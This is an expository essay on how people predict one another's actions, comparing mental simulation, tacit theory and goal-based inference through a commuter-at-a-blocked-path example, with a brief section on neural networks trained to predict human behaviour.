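# Why simulation-based prediction requires a predictor that resembles its target

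## Three ways to predict what someone will do

People spend much of the day predicting one another. A driver expects the car ahead to brake for a red light, and a chess player expects her opponent to defend a threatened bishop. Philosophers and psychologists call this ability "mindreading", "folk psychology" or "theory of mind", and they have disagreed since the 1980s about how it works. On one account, simulation, people use their own minds as a model of other minds. They imagine the other person's situation, use their own decision-making process to reach a decision in it, and expect the other person to act on the same decision. The prediction is only as reliable as the two minds are similar. Rival accounts explain the same predictions without requiring this similarity.

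A commuter walks to the station every weekday by a path along a canal. This morning a fence blocks the path, and her train leaves in fifteen minutes. She can take the main road, which takes twenty minutes, or cut across a playing field, which takes twelve but will soak her shoes because it rained all night. A neighbour sees her stop at the fence and wonders which way she will go. He is the *predictor*, the system that makes the prediction, and she is the *target*, the agent whose action he predicts. Her *decision machinery* is whatever process turns her beliefs, desires and situation into a choice, whether that is careful weighing or a flash of irritation.

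On any other morning, the neighbour could predict that she would take the canal path because she took it yesterday and the day before. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, the developmental psychologists Csibra and Gergely (2007) treat such learned links between actions and their usual results as a separate mechanism, which is fast when the action is familiar. They point out that it fails when the situation rules out the familiar action, because a stored link offers no substitute. The fence rules out the canal path, so the neighbour now has to predict something he has never seen her do.

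### Imagining oneself in her place

He can imagine himself at the fence. In *Folk Psychology*, the philosophers Stich and Nichols (1992) explain how this might work in more detail than its supporters had, then argue against it. They start with a sketch of an ordinary mind, which they admit is oversimplified. A person has a large store of beliefs, some from perception and some from inference, and a store of desires. Some desires, such as wanting a drink, come from the state of the body. Others, such as wanting to go to the kitchen, are sub-goals that the decision-making system produces. That system takes beliefs and desires as input and sends a decision to the mechanisms that control movement.

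Suppose that a person can run his decision-making process on imagined inputs without acting on the result. This is *off-line use*. The imagined beliefs and desires that stand in for the target's are *pretend inputs*. *Simulation*, in general, is predicting a target by running a process that resembles the target's own and using the outcome as the prediction.

The neighbour is at home with no train to catch. To simulate the commuter, he sets his own situation aside and gives his decision-making system the pretend belief that the canal path is shut, pretend beliefs about the two other routes, and the pretend desire to be on the train. The system processes these as it would real beliefs and desires, and produces a decision to cross the field. He stays where he is because the decision is disconnected from movement. Gordon (1986) writes in *Folk Psychology as Simulation* that the decision "ends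 up as an anticipation" of the other person's behaviour.

He didn't need to know how people in general weigh wet feet against a missed train, because he could rely on his own dislike of each. The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* calls such a predictor "knowledge-poor" because he uses a skill, the construction of pretend states, where a theorist would use information. Stich and Nichols allow that the whole process could be unconscious, so that he is aware only of the prediction. The same procedure would also work for predicting oneself. To find out what I would do if I believed there was a burglar in the basement, I feed that belief into my decision-making system and see what decision results.

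Choosing the pretend inputs is the hard part. Suppose the neighbour can see from his window that someone has locked the gate on the far side of the field, but the commuter cannot. If he accidentally includes this knowledge in the pretend inputs, he will predict that she takes the road, when in fact she crosses the field. He has made an *egocentric error*, which means he has wrongly attributed to the target the belief, preference or choice he would have himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) explains that simulation theorists expect people to make such errors. On their view, a predictor begins by treating the target's states as the same as his own, and holding his own back takes effort.

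### Applying what one knows about people

The neighbour could ignore his own inclinations and reason from what he knows about people. *Theory-based prediction* is predicting a target from stored information about how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of what this information might be: if someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide to do it. The commuter wants to catch her train and believes that crossing the field will let her, so, other things being equal, she will cross it.

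The qualification matters here because the commuter presumably also wants dry feet and believes that the road will keep them dry, and the same law applied to that desire and belief predicts that she will take the road. To predict which way she will go, the neighbour needs to know more, either about how strongly people tend to hold these desires or about this woman in particular. Simulation theorists have pressed this point. People readily see exceptions to rules of this sort, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they may do so by putting themselves in the other person's situation. If so, they are using simulation even when they seem only to be following a rule. A defender of theory-based prediction can answer that the information people store is richer than the sample laws.

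Hardly anyone could write such laws down, and the theory view does not require them to. The usual comparison is with grammar. Davies (1994) opens an outline of the debate by asking how a normal adult can judge whether a sentence of her own language is grammatical. Speakers do this at once, though few can state the rules. A *tacit theory* is a body of information that guides a person's predictions even though she cannot put it into words. Supporters of the theory view disagree about where people get this information. Some think children build and revise it from evidence, much as scientists do. Others think most of it is innate and matures on a timetable.

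A tacit theory can also be wrong. Stich and Nichols, in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, define it as a body of information about psychological processes "or perhaps mis-information". If the neighbour's theory includes the false generalisation that office workers never walk on wet grass, he will predict that an office worker will take the road, whatever he would do himself. Psychologists can look for this kind of mistake, which should come from errors in the predictor's theory if he is using one, whereas a simulator's mistakes should reflect his own states.

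Stich and Nichols illustrate the contrast with an aeroplane. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate it from the plane's specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics. Or she can build a model, put it in a wind tunnel and watch. She still needs a little theory to decide which properties of the plane to copy, but she can then base her prediction on what the model does without understanding why it does it.

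### Asking what would get her to the train

The neighbour can also predict what the commuter will do using very little psychology of either kind. He assumes her goal is to be on the platform before the train leaves. He looks at the fence, field, road and station, and works out which available route would get her there most efficiently. He predicts that she will cross the field, because the road would make her late.

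This is *goal-based inference*, which psychologists call teleological reasoning. It rests on the *rationality principle*, the assumption that an agent takes the most efficient means to its goal that its situation allows. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes the reasoning as a relation among three things: the action, the goal state and the constraints of physical reality. A predictor who knows any two of them can often work out the third. If the neighbour had known nothing about the train but had seen the commuter striding through wet grass beside a good road, he could have inferred that she was in a hurry. Researchers call this inference from action to goal inverse planning when they formalise it as Bayesian inference over the goals that would make the action a sensible plan.

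A blocked path is close to the standard case for goal-based prediction. In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely say that one advantage of goal-based inference is that it yields predictions when the environment changes but the goal does not. They also stress that efficiency depends on more than distance, since a longer detour can be better than a short route through a gap so narrow that the agent must squeeze. A predictor therefore has to know something about the agent's body. For example, if the commuter were on crutches, the field might well be the slower route.

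This calculation is about fences and fields, so it does not itself require the predictor to think about anyone's mind. Csibra and Gergely believe that even adults usually ignore the target's beliefs, and consider them only when they have reason to think the target is mistaken about the situation. The locked gate would be such a reason, because the commuter believes it is open. The neighbour would then have to work out which route would be efficient if the gate were open.

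Goal-based inference is arguably theory-based prediction with a very short theory, since the rationality principle is itself a generalisation about agents. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) even uses the phrase "naive theory of rational action". The distinction is still worth keeping, because a predictor who relies on the principle needs no account of what goes on inside the target. He only needs to know the target's goal, its surroundings and roughly how much effort its possible actions take.

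### Why one correct prediction settles little

The neighbour could use any of the three methods to predict that the commuter will cross the field, so if she does, an observer cannot tell from her choice which method he used. Csibra and Gergely concede in *'Obsessed with goals'* that goal-based inference can hardly be distinguished from simulation when people predict other people's actions. Imagining what he would do is a natural way for a human predictor to find the efficient route, because he too normally takes the most efficient route available.

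A predictor can also combine these methods. He might simulate first and then correct the result using what he knows about the target, as in *I would keep to the road, but she never minds the rain*. Alvin Goldman, one of the founders of the simulation view, favours a hybrid of this sort. Inverse planning can also be either simulation or theory. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) distinguishes running one's own planning system in reverse, which is simulation, from reversing a stored model of how planning works, which is theory. He adds that the researchers who developed inverse planning accepted that either reading fits their data.

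The three methods make different assumptions. Simulation requires the target to be like the predictor, goal-based inference requires the target to act efficiently, and theory-based prediction requires the stored information to be true. A test is informative when some of these assumptions hold and the others fail, for example when the neighbour hates wet shoes and the commuter does not care about them, or when the figure at the fence is a delivery robot.

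### Where the debate began

When philosophers first proposed simulation in its modern form, most of their colleagues assumed the theory view was correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* traces that view to Wilfrid Sellars, who suggested in 1956 that people understand mental states through a "folk" theory they acquire from their culture, not by looking inward. By 1980 the view was called the "theory-theory". It also matched the way cognitive science explained most abilities, from grammar to arithmetic, by positing a store of internal knowledge.

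In 1986, Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper that departed from this view. In *Replication and Functionalism* (reprinted in 2003), Heal objected to the idea that we view other people as we view stars or clouds, as complex objects whose insides we must guess at from their behaviour. She argued that we replicate their thinking instead. Goldman joined them in 1989. The idea had older roots in David Hume's and Adam Smith's work on sympathy, and in the work of philosophers of history who held that historians must re-enter the point of view of the people they study.

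Simulation appealed to philosophers partly because it seemed to require fewer resources. Gordon asks why a system would develop a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in. Simulation also offered a reply to philosophers who held that beliefs and desires do not exist, on the grounds that the folk theory that posits them is false. As Stich and Nichols observe, if ordinary people have no such theory, it cannot be false.

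Goal-based inference came from developmental psychology. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues reported in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995) that one-year-olds expect an agent to take the most rational course towards its goal in a new situation. Gergely and Csibra later argued that infants form this expectation without attributing mental states to the agent.

### Networks trained to predict people

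Neural networks can also predict what people do. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, billions in a large language model. To train one on human text, engineers give it the opening of a document and have it assign a probability to every possible next word. They then adjust the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word the writer actually used, and repeat this across an enormous quantity of text. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes this phase, pretraining, and notes that predicting text accurately involves, among other things, generating realistic dialogue between people. The same procedure works on choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained an existing language model on people's recorded behaviour in psychological experiments, 160 of them according to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation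 Models of Human Cognition* (2026). In both cases, training reduces the gap between the network's output and the record but doesn't specify how the network should produce that output. Suppose engineers trained a network on ten thousand commuters at ten thousand closed paths. It might come to weigh wet shoes against missed trains much as the commuters did, or it might store regularities about commuters, compute efficient routes, or do something nobody has a name for. If the predictions were equally good, the training score would be the same. For this reason, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a match in behaviour indicates a match in mechanism.

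Philosophers first asked about neighbours and commuters whether predicting people accurately requires a process like theirs, and the same question applies to machines.

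## Why a simulator must resemble what it simulates

The neighbour who imagines himself at the fence is using his own mind as a stand-in for the commuter's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted in 1987 that anyone could do this without a theory. He wrote that if he imagined being a suspension bridge and wondered what he would do when the wind blew, what came to mind would depend on his knowledge of physics. He asked why imagining that he had another person's beliefs should be any different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with someone who believes that no bridge can hold more than its own weight. If he pictures a three-ton elephant stepping onto a two-ton bridge, he will picture the bridge collapsing. He learns nothing about bridges, because he has only applied a false belief that he already held.

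If imagining people works in the same way, simulation is just theory-based prediction. The neighbour's accuracy would then depend on whether his beliefs about people were true, and his resemblance to the commuter would make no difference.

### Running a process instead of describing it

Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman agreed with Dennett that someone who imagines being a suspension bridge needs a theory to supply each step, because nothing in a human being behaves like a bridge. But they replied that someone who imagines being another person already has a process of the right kind and can run it. Goldman called the first kind of simulation theory-driven and the second process-driven. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, quotes the two conditions under which Goldman thought a simulation could be accurate without a theory. The process that drives the simulation must be the same as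 the one that drives the target, or relevantly similar to it, and both must start from the same or relevantly similar states. When these conditions hold, predictor and target end up in matching states, even if the predictor doesn't know how the process works.

Stich and Nichols explain why people might differ from bridges in this respect. The engineer in their wind-tunnel example only has to watch her model. If she imagines the tunnel instead, she has no model to watch, and unless stored information about planes guides her imagination, a correct prediction "would be magic". But someone who imagines a person does have a real human mind to observe, his own.

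Heal used the same analogy in a 1996 paper, which Stich and Nichols quote at length in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997). In her example, engineers use a model to predict how a full-sized aircraft of the same shape will behave, because they are convinced that the two will behave alike, at least across a usefully wide range of conditions. Heal thinks people likewise rely on their minds working similarly when they predict one another.

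To predict how an aircraft will behave from a model in a wind tunnel, engineers must be convinced that the two are similar. If the model has straight wings and the aircraft has swept ones, the tunnel still gives accurate measurements of the model, but the engineers have no reason to expect the aircraft to match them, and measuring more carefully wouldn't help.

Fisher (2006), in *Does simulation theory really involve simulation?*, defines simulation as a way of using one process to learn about another. It differs from other ways of learning because its non-accidental success requires the simulating process to reflect significant aspects of the simulated one. The requirement is limited to non-accidental success because a bad simulation can still be right by luck. Applied to minds, this gives the *resemblance requirement*: simulation succeeds non-accidentally only where the predictor's process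 matches the target's in the respects that affect the outcome.

The requirement applies only to some of what people call simulation. Meteorologists say that their computers simulate storms, but the computers do not resemble storms. *The Concept of Simulation in Control-Theoretic Accounts of Motor Control* (Herschbach, 2008) describes a distinction by Goldman that covers such cases. A weather program describes the states of the atmosphere in symbols and calculates later states from laws of physics. A scale model of the solar system represents the planets with balls of the right relative sizes that move in similar orbits. The model has to resemble the solar system, while the program only has to describe the weather correctly. Goldman groups theory-based prediction with the weather program and mental simulation with the scale model.

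Even a predictor whose mind matches the target's may go wrong when he simulates her off-line, using pretend beliefs and desires. Stich and Nichols distinguish this from a simpler method, in which the predictor actually puts himself in the target's situation. For example, he can predict how an Ames room, a distorted room in which a dog can look larger than a man, will look to someone else by looking through the viewing window himself. Stich could likewise predict Nichols's answer to 123 + 456 + 789 by doing the sum. They regard these cases as uncontroversial. They find prediction from pretend inputs more doubtful, since it works only if the mind can produce pretend beliefs and desires and its decision machinery treats them more or less as it treats real ones. The neighbour might do exactly what the commuter does if he were really about to miss a train, and still mispredict her because imagined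 panic moves him less than real panic would.

Some causes of behaviour cannot be imagined into effect at all. Suppose the commuter has taken a sedative. The neighbour can pretend to believe that he has taken one, but this will not make him drowsy. Heal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, therefore limits simulation to processes that work through the content of mental states, such as reasoning from a belief and a desire to a decision. To predict the effects of a drug, people need stored information about the drug. (They could also swallow one themselves, as Stich and Nichols point out, which is the simpler method again.)

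### An illustration with numbers

The short derivation below, which uses invented figures for illustration, separates the two ways a simulation can go wrong. Let *x* stand for everything about the commuter's beliefs, desires and situation that bears on her choice, and let D_T(*x*) be the choice her decision machinery produces from it. The neighbour cannot observe *x* directly, so he runs his own machinery, D_P, on pretend inputs *x′*. His prediction, D_P(*x′*), is wrong whenever it differs from D_T(*x*).

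Now consider D_T(*x′*), the choice that the commuter would have made if the neighbour's pretend inputs had been true of her. If his machinery agrees with hers on those inputs, then D_P(*x′*) = D_T(*x′*). If his mistakes about her situation make no difference to what she would choose, then D_T(*x′*) = D_T(*x*). When both equations hold, his prediction is correct. Every wrong prediction must therefore involve a failure of at least one of them, which means that

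P[D_P(*x′*) ≠ D_T(*x*)] ≤ P[D_P(*x′*) ≠ D_T(*x′*)] + P[D_T(*x′*) ≠ D_T(*x*)].

The first term on the right is the rate at which the two sets of machinery produce different choices from the same inputs. The second is the rate at which the neighbour's inputs are wrong in a way that would change the target's choice. Mistaking the colour of the fence adds nothing to the second term, because she would go the same way whatever its colour.

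Suppose a person makes 1,000 predictions by simulation. In 10% of them, his decision-making process gives a different result from the target's on the same inputs, and in 15%, he is mistaken about the target's beliefs or desires in a way that matters. He can then be wrong at most 250 times. If he learns exactly what each target believes and wants, this removes the second source of error. He will still be wrong 100 times, provided the two processes differ as often on true inputs as they did on mistaken ones. He could reduce this number by becoming more like his targets or by learning how he differs from them, but not by learning more about their situations.

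The bound is an upper limit because the two kinds of mistake can cancel. Suppose the neighbour thinks the commuter has twenty-five minutes until her train, when she has fifteen. With twenty-five minutes, she would take the road, which takes twenty, to keep her shoes dry. The neighbour doesn't mind wet shoes and would cross the field anyway, so he predicts that she will too. She does cross it, because she doesn't have time for the road, so he is right only because he made two mistakes. If the two kinds of failure are independent, they coincide in 15 cases out of 1,000. If there are also only two options, they cancel in each of those cases, so he is wrong 220 times and accidentally right fifteen times.

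The derivation also shows that resemblance can be local, because D_P and D_T need to agree only on the inputs that come up. Two people who would disagree about everything on a battlefield may still predict each other very well at a railway station. *Simulation and the predictive brain* (2020) gives a similar condition, that a simulation represents a situation relevantly like the target's with regard to the feature the predictor wants to know about.

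### How deep the resemblance has to go

The derivation does not specify how the two sets of machinery reach their choices. Two systems can have the same outputs and differ in every other way. Cognitive scientists often compare systems at three levels that the vision researcher David Marr distinguished in 1982: what a system computes, what algorithm it uses, and what physical structure carries out the algorithm. A person and a pocket calculator that both add 2 and 3 compute the same thing, but they may use different algorithms and are physically different.

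A match at the first level is enough for accuracy alone. But *Simulation Theory*, following Fisher, argues that simulation theorists must have a closer match in mind. A calculator, an abacus, a look-up table and a child counting on her fingers all give the same result as a person who adds 2 and 3 in her head. If matching the result were enough, nearly anything would count as a simulation, including many predictions from a theory. Fisher calls this kind of match abstract. In a concrete match, the two systems are of the same type, and the prediction succeeds because they share fine-grained details, as a working model rocket shares the parts and proportions of the real one. Both Fisher and *Simulation Theory* conclude that simulation theorists need concrete similarity to make a distinctive claim.

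A deeper match also helps the predictor, who cannot check in advance that his outputs agree with the target's in every situation. He has much more reason to expect agreement in untested cases if both minds run the same algorithm than if they only happen to have agreed so far.

Simulation theorists have disagreed about how to include these levels in a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their proposals with Lisa, who is looking at a yellow banana while someone else pictures one. On the simplest proposal, one mental state simulates another if it resembles it in significant respects. Resemblance is symmetric, so Lisa's seeing would then count as a simulation of the other person's picturing, which is absurd. Goldman added the condition that the simulating state must fulfil one of its functions in resembling the other state. This rules out Lisa's seeing, which does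 not have the function of resembling imagery, but allows the picturing, since visual imagery plausibly does have the function of resembling seeing.

Susan Hurley, another defender of simulation, thought that this was still too permissive. In the encyclopedia's version of her objection, Rosanna the Super-Reasoner calculates a perfect mental image of a banana from detailed knowledge of how vision works. Her image resembles Lisa's experience and has the function of doing so, but she produced it entirely by theory. Hurley therefore defined a simulation as a state produced by reusing, for a secondary purpose, the same type of mechanism that produces the original state in its primary use. Goldman replied that someone who uses his visual system to picture the Golden Gate Bridge is reusing the right mechanism but is not simulating a person who sees a banana. The encyclopedia's final definition requires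 both that the states resemble each other and that the simulator reuses the mechanism.

The encyclopedia uses "mechanism" for a physical structure, such as a part of the brain, so the combined definition requires a match at the third level. Heal objected to this. Suppose the human mind contains two decision-making mechanisms. One turns real beliefs and desires into real decisions, and the other follows exactly the same logical principles but turns imagined beliefs and desires into imagined decisions. Frank wants a beer, believes he can buy one at the Central Café, and decides with his first mechanism to go in. Someone else imagines having the same desire and belief, and her second mechanism produces an imagined decision to go in. Heal thinks that this should still count as a simulation, although the imaginer has reused nothing, and that a definition should therefore make no claims about mechanisms.

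Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft gave two reasons for doubting that people have two separate mechanisms. One mechanism is more economical, and people's real beliefs and desires constantly influence the decisions they imagine, which would be puzzling if two mechanisms ran separately. These reasons concern how human minds work and don't settle the point about definition. Brain evidence would not easily decide the matter either. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, allows that researchers might find different brain areas active in hypothetical and ordinary thinking. But she says it would be very unclear whether this refuted off-line use, because nobody has good criteria for when two stretches of brain activity belong to the same cognitive structure.

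Heal's imaginer predicts Frank just as accurately with two mechanisms as with one, so long as both follow the same principles as Frank's. A shared mechanism would still make a practical difference over time. If a person with only one mechanism grows more cautious with age, her predictions of her cautious contemporaries change along with her own choices. With two mechanisms, something would have to update the second whenever the first changed.

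### Whether relying on similarity is already a theory

Frank Jackson argued in 1999 that simulation itself depends on theory. If simulation works only between similar minds, he reasoned, the simulator must assume that the target is similar to him. That assumption presumably comes from a general principle, something like "human beings are psychologically similar", which is a piece of theory about human psychology.

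The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one reply, that Jackson has confused what makes a process work with what the process has to represent. Salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, but it does not have to represent that structure to dissolve. Simulation can depend on similarity in the same way. The neighbour's prediction is accurate because he and the commuter are alike, whether or not he has ever considered the matter. This fits the simulation theorists' view that people treat others' states as the same as their own by default, since they can do so without any belief about human nature.

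The reply works against the claim that simulation *requires* a belief in similarity, but it does less to show why anyone should trust the result. *Simulation versus theory-theory* defines simulation partly as imagining that grounds or justifies the attribution, and notes that the debate looks very different depending on what justification means. If a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produces it, as Goldman holds, the neighbour's similarity to the commuter can justify his attribution without his noticing it, and the salt reply is enough. If the neighbour must be able to give a reason for relying on his own reactions, he will have to appeal to Jackson's principle that he and the commuter are alike.

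Many simulation theorists have conceded the principle. Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, quotes a version that Martin Davies and Tony Stone call the Me-You Principle: if my mental life would be a certain way in some circumstances, then, other things being equal, the mental life of another person in those circumstances is that way too. She lists Goldman, Heal, and Currie and Ravenscroft among those who accept that simulation needs a background assumption of this sort. They give up little by accepting it, because the principle only allows the neighbour to transfer his decision to the commuter. He still has to run the process to find out what the decision will be.

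However, a predictor who relies on his similarity to the target without representing it gets no warning when the target is different. His own decision-making process will produce a decision for a delivery robot at the fence as readily as for a commuter.

### The spare heart and the threat of collapse

A more radical objection is that the process itself might be a theory. This objection depends on what it takes to have a tacit theory, and the usual account comes from Gareth Evans and Davies. Robins explains it with reading aloud. Someone who pronounces "dancer", "delusional" and "doctrinarian" correctly may have memorised each word, or she may tacitly know a rule that links the letter *d* to its sound. On the Evans–Davies account, she knows the rule if a single state inside her is responsible for all these pronunciations. In general, a person tacitly knows a theory if the causal structure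 inside her mirrors the logical structure of the theory, with a separate inner state for each rule.

Heal, though herself a simulation theorist, used this account to show how easily simulation could turn into theory. She imagines a man who can unhook his own heart, feed it pretend inputs and observe what it does. When he learns that somebody has climbed three flights of stairs, there is a slight disturbance in his chest, and it comes to mind that the other person's heart rate rises to 120 beats a minute. The size, layout and muscle resilience of his heart each affect a whole group of his predictions. If illness changed one of these features, that group would change together, just as if he had altered one axiom of a theory of hearts. By the Evans–Davies test, he has a tacit theory of the heart simply because he has a heart he can consult. A mind run off-line would be a tacit theory of minds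 for the same reason.

Heal notices two oddities in this kind of tacit theory. It seems guaranteed to be true as long as the inner heart is like the others, and it makes no sense to suppose that someone who has the theory might forget part of it. She thinks these oddities suggest a superior form of tacit knowledge and are no reason to deny that it is tacit knowledge.

Davies thought that simulation theorists could avoid attributing a theory of mental states to the simulator by being careful about what the simulator imagines. If the neighbour moves from the thought "I believe that the path is shut" to "I intend to cross the field", he is moving between thoughts about mental states, and a mechanism that produces such moves might well embody a theory of those states. If he instead imagines *believing* that the path is shut, the content of his thought is simply that the path is shut. He then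 moves between thoughts about paths and fields, and a mechanism that connects those does not embody a psychological theory.

Davies and Stone developed this reply in 2001, using an example that Robins describes. Vincent knows that Yvonne believes "A or B" and "not B", and wants to know whether she believes A. He starts from a statement of her beliefs, takes on the thoughts "A or B" and "not B" himself, concludes A, and predicts that Yvonne believes A. The first and last steps move between Yvonne's beliefs and his own thoughts, and may need the Me-You Principle. The middle step, the simulation itself, uses only a rule of logic, and knowing that rule is different from knowing that people usually reason by it.

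Robins argues that the rescue fails in any realistic case. Suppose Yvonne wants to visit the zoo, believes that she will go if it is sunny, and believes that it is sunny now. Vincent can predict that she will go, but only if he keeps track of which of his inputs are beliefs and which are desires. If he started from a *desire* that it be sunny, he would reach a different prediction. Robins concludes that the middle step must carry information about types of mental state, which makes it psychological. She adds that the rescue would be awkward for Goldman even if it succeeded, because he had recommended simulation as the method that needs less tacit knowledge. Davies and Stone allow that simulation uses some tacit knowledge, if only of logic.

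Her example shows that the simulator must treat beliefs and desires differently, but it is less clear that he must *represent* them as beliefs and desires. When Vincent himself hopes for sun, he doesn't pack as though he expected it. He needs no theory of hoping and expecting to do this, because the two states play different roles in his decision machinery. If pretend desires enter that machinery where real desires do, it can keep them apart from pretend beliefs in the same way. Heal has an objection to Davies that is harder to answer. Whatever happens in between, the predictor starts from the thought that somebody believes something and ends with a thought about what that person will think or do. A regular pattern will link the first thought to the last, and on the Evans–Davies account a tacit theory requires only such a pattern with a matching causal structure behind it.

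Whether simulation collapses into theory therefore depends largely on how broadly one defines "theory". Stich and Nichols count a prediction as theory-based only if it draws on information outside the predictor's own decision-making system. Heal points out that on this definition a person who consults a spare mind is using a theory and a person who unhooks her only mind is not, and she doubts that anything important in the philosophy of mind depends on the difference. She prefers to ask about abilities. A person who wonders what would follow if it rained uses the same ability that she uses to judge that it is raining, with some added sophistication, and nobody supposes that she has one theory of actual rain and another of possible rain. Heal proposes that thinking about someone else's thought of rain extends that ability further. She also suspects, without claiming to have proved it, that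 no humanly knowable theory could deliver the specific predictions that people make, in which case there would be nothing for the simulator's mind to mirror.

The resemblance requirement holds whichever side is right. Even if Heal's man calls his spare heart a theory, he can use it to predict other people's heart rates only if their hearts are like it, and he can't use it to predict the heart rate of an octopus, which has three hearts. A theory in the ordinary sense doesn't have this restriction, since a cardiologist can learn facts that are true of octopus hearts and false of her own. The restriction applies when the information takes the form of a working specimen, because a specimen is a reliable guide only to things of its own kind.

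### Predicting without resembling

Accurate prediction does not show that a predictor resembles its target. Suppose someone recorded what thousands of commuters did at closed paths in a table, with a row for each combination of distance, weather and time to spare. The table could predict the next commuter very well, even though it has no desire for dry shoes and does not weigh options. This is not a counterexample to the resemblance requirement, because the requirement applies only to simulation and the table does not simulate. Accuracy alone does not show that a trained network resembles its target either.

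Stich can predict Nichols's answer to 123 + 456 + 789 equally well by adding the numbers in his head or by using a calculator. If Nichols is competent, any sound method, even one unlike his own, will give his answer of 1,368. But if Nichols always forgets to carry, he will get 1,258, and Stich will mispredict him every time if he uses the calculator. To predict him correctly, Stich must either know about the fault or share it. Resemblance therefore matters most where people depart from the correct answer, or where there isn't one, as when someone weighs wet shoes against a missed train. This is partly why psychologists have looked to prediction errors for evidence about which method people use.

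A predictor can also resemble its target without relying on the resemblance. *Simulation Theory* borrows a case from the philosopher William Ramsey. A spectator at a baseball game sees that a runner has strayed too far from first base and that the pitcher has noticed. She reasons that the pitcher wants to get the runner out and will throw to first. Her eyes and reasoning worked much as the pitcher's did, but she used them in the normal way, to learn facts about the game, and then applied what she knows about pitchers. A recording of her brain might look like evidence of simulation even though, on Ramsey's account, she was not simulating anyone.

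Finally, a simulator can make up for a difference it knows about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone predicting how an acquaintance will vote. The predictor thinks candidate A is the obvious choice by any reasonable standard. Then he recalls things the acquaintance has said, and her tastes in clothes, food and entertainment. He tries to take these on as an actor takes on a part, and finds that the person he is now imagining might choose candidate B.

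He could also leave the simulation alone and correct its output. If he knows that his acquaintance votes against him in nine elections out of ten, he can predict the opposite of his own choice and be right nine times out of ten. In the terms of the derivation, the error now depends on how far his *corrected* machinery differs from the target's. But the correction relies on a stored fact about the acquaintance, and using such a fact is theory-based prediction. The less the two have in common, the more such facts he will need. To predict a suspension bridge, he would need so many that running his own mind first would add nothing, as Dennett said.

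## Predicting action from goals

Goal-based inference lets a person predict an agent he does not resemble, as long as the agent pursues its goal efficiently. For example, a man watching a delivery robot learns little about its route by imagining himself in its place, because the robot does not share concerns of his such as keeping his shoes dry. But if he knows which house it is going to, he can work out the most efficient route for its wheels and expect it to go that way.

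### The rationality principle

In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, the developmental psychologist Gergely divides the rationality principle into two assumptions: actions serve to bring about future states of the world, and an agent brings about its goal by the most efficient action its situation allows. An observer can use the principle to test an interpretation. If a woman vaults a wall and then sits on a bench, the wall justifies the vault, and the observer can conclude that she jumped to reach the bench. If she makes the same leap over level grass, she had an easier way to reach the bench, so the observer has to look for a different goal, such as exercise, or for an obstacle he cannot see, such as a wire.

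Efficiency is always relative to a goal. Csibra and Gergely point out that a path can only be the shortest to a particular destination, so anyone who expects an agent to take the shortest path has already attributed a goal to it.

Without some such principle, an observer can infer neither the action from the goal nor the goal from the action. Csibra and Gergely call both inverse problems, meaning that the evidence fits many answers. Suppose a friend wants coffee. She could fill the kettle, design a new coffee machine or plant a coffee bush in the garden. All of these end in coffee, so the goal alone does not rule any out. Or suppose she pours water from a bottle into a cup. She may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, and the pouring looks the same in each case.

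Vision involves a similar problem, since infinitely many arrangements of objects could cast the same flat image on the retina. People see depth anyway, partly because their visual system treats light as coming from above, which is nearly always true outdoors but can be false near a lamp on the floor. The rationality principle narrows the possible interpretations of an action in the same way. An observer expects someone who wants coffee to boil a kettle, which takes minutes, rather than grow the coffee, which takes years. The friend probably wanted to fill the cup, because she could have emptied the bottle into the sink without having to aim. Like the assumption about light, the principle can be false, and an observer who relies on it will misinterpret an agent who wastes effort.

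The philosopher Stephen Butterfill, in his lecture *Origins of Mind*, presents planning and goal attribution as two short arguments. A planning agent starts from a goal, finds a best available means of reaching it, and adopts that means. An observer starts from the means the agent has adopted, finds an outcome for which it is a best available means, and concludes that this outcome is the goal. Both arguments depend on the same middle step, so a system that can work out the best way to reach an outcome can use this ability to understand others as well as to act.

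### Three mechanisms and what each assumes

Assumptions other than efficiency could also narrow the possible answers. Csibra and Gergely compare three mechanisms that people might use, each with its own assumption.

A predictor who relies on learned associations assumes that an action will have the effect that similar actions had before, and that people will pursue a goal in the way they usually do. Most everyday behaviour is routine, so he is often right, but he cannot predict what someone will do when an obstacle such as a fence rules out the usual action. Associations also give him no way to tell which of an action's familiar effects is its goal. Running usually makes people sweat, but an observer who sees a man running towards a bus stop infers that the man wants to catch a bus, not that he wants to sweat.

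A predictor who simulates assumes that the target has the same physical abilities and preferences as he does. To infer a goal, he can try candidate goals in his own planning system until its output matches the action he sees. He can still predict what the target will do when the usual action is impossible, because he can plan an alternative himself. The method fails when the target's body is unlike his, or when the target does something he could not do.

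Teleological (goal-based) reasoning assumes that the target acts efficiently. Csibra and Gergely think this is usually true because living things tend to conserve energy. Teleological reasoning works for unfamiliar agents and new actions, but it is slower than recalling an association and needs background knowledge about the target and its surroundings. Without that knowledge it gives wrong predictions. For example, infants who have not yet learned what human bodies can do may expect a person to make an impossible movement because it looks like the most efficient one.

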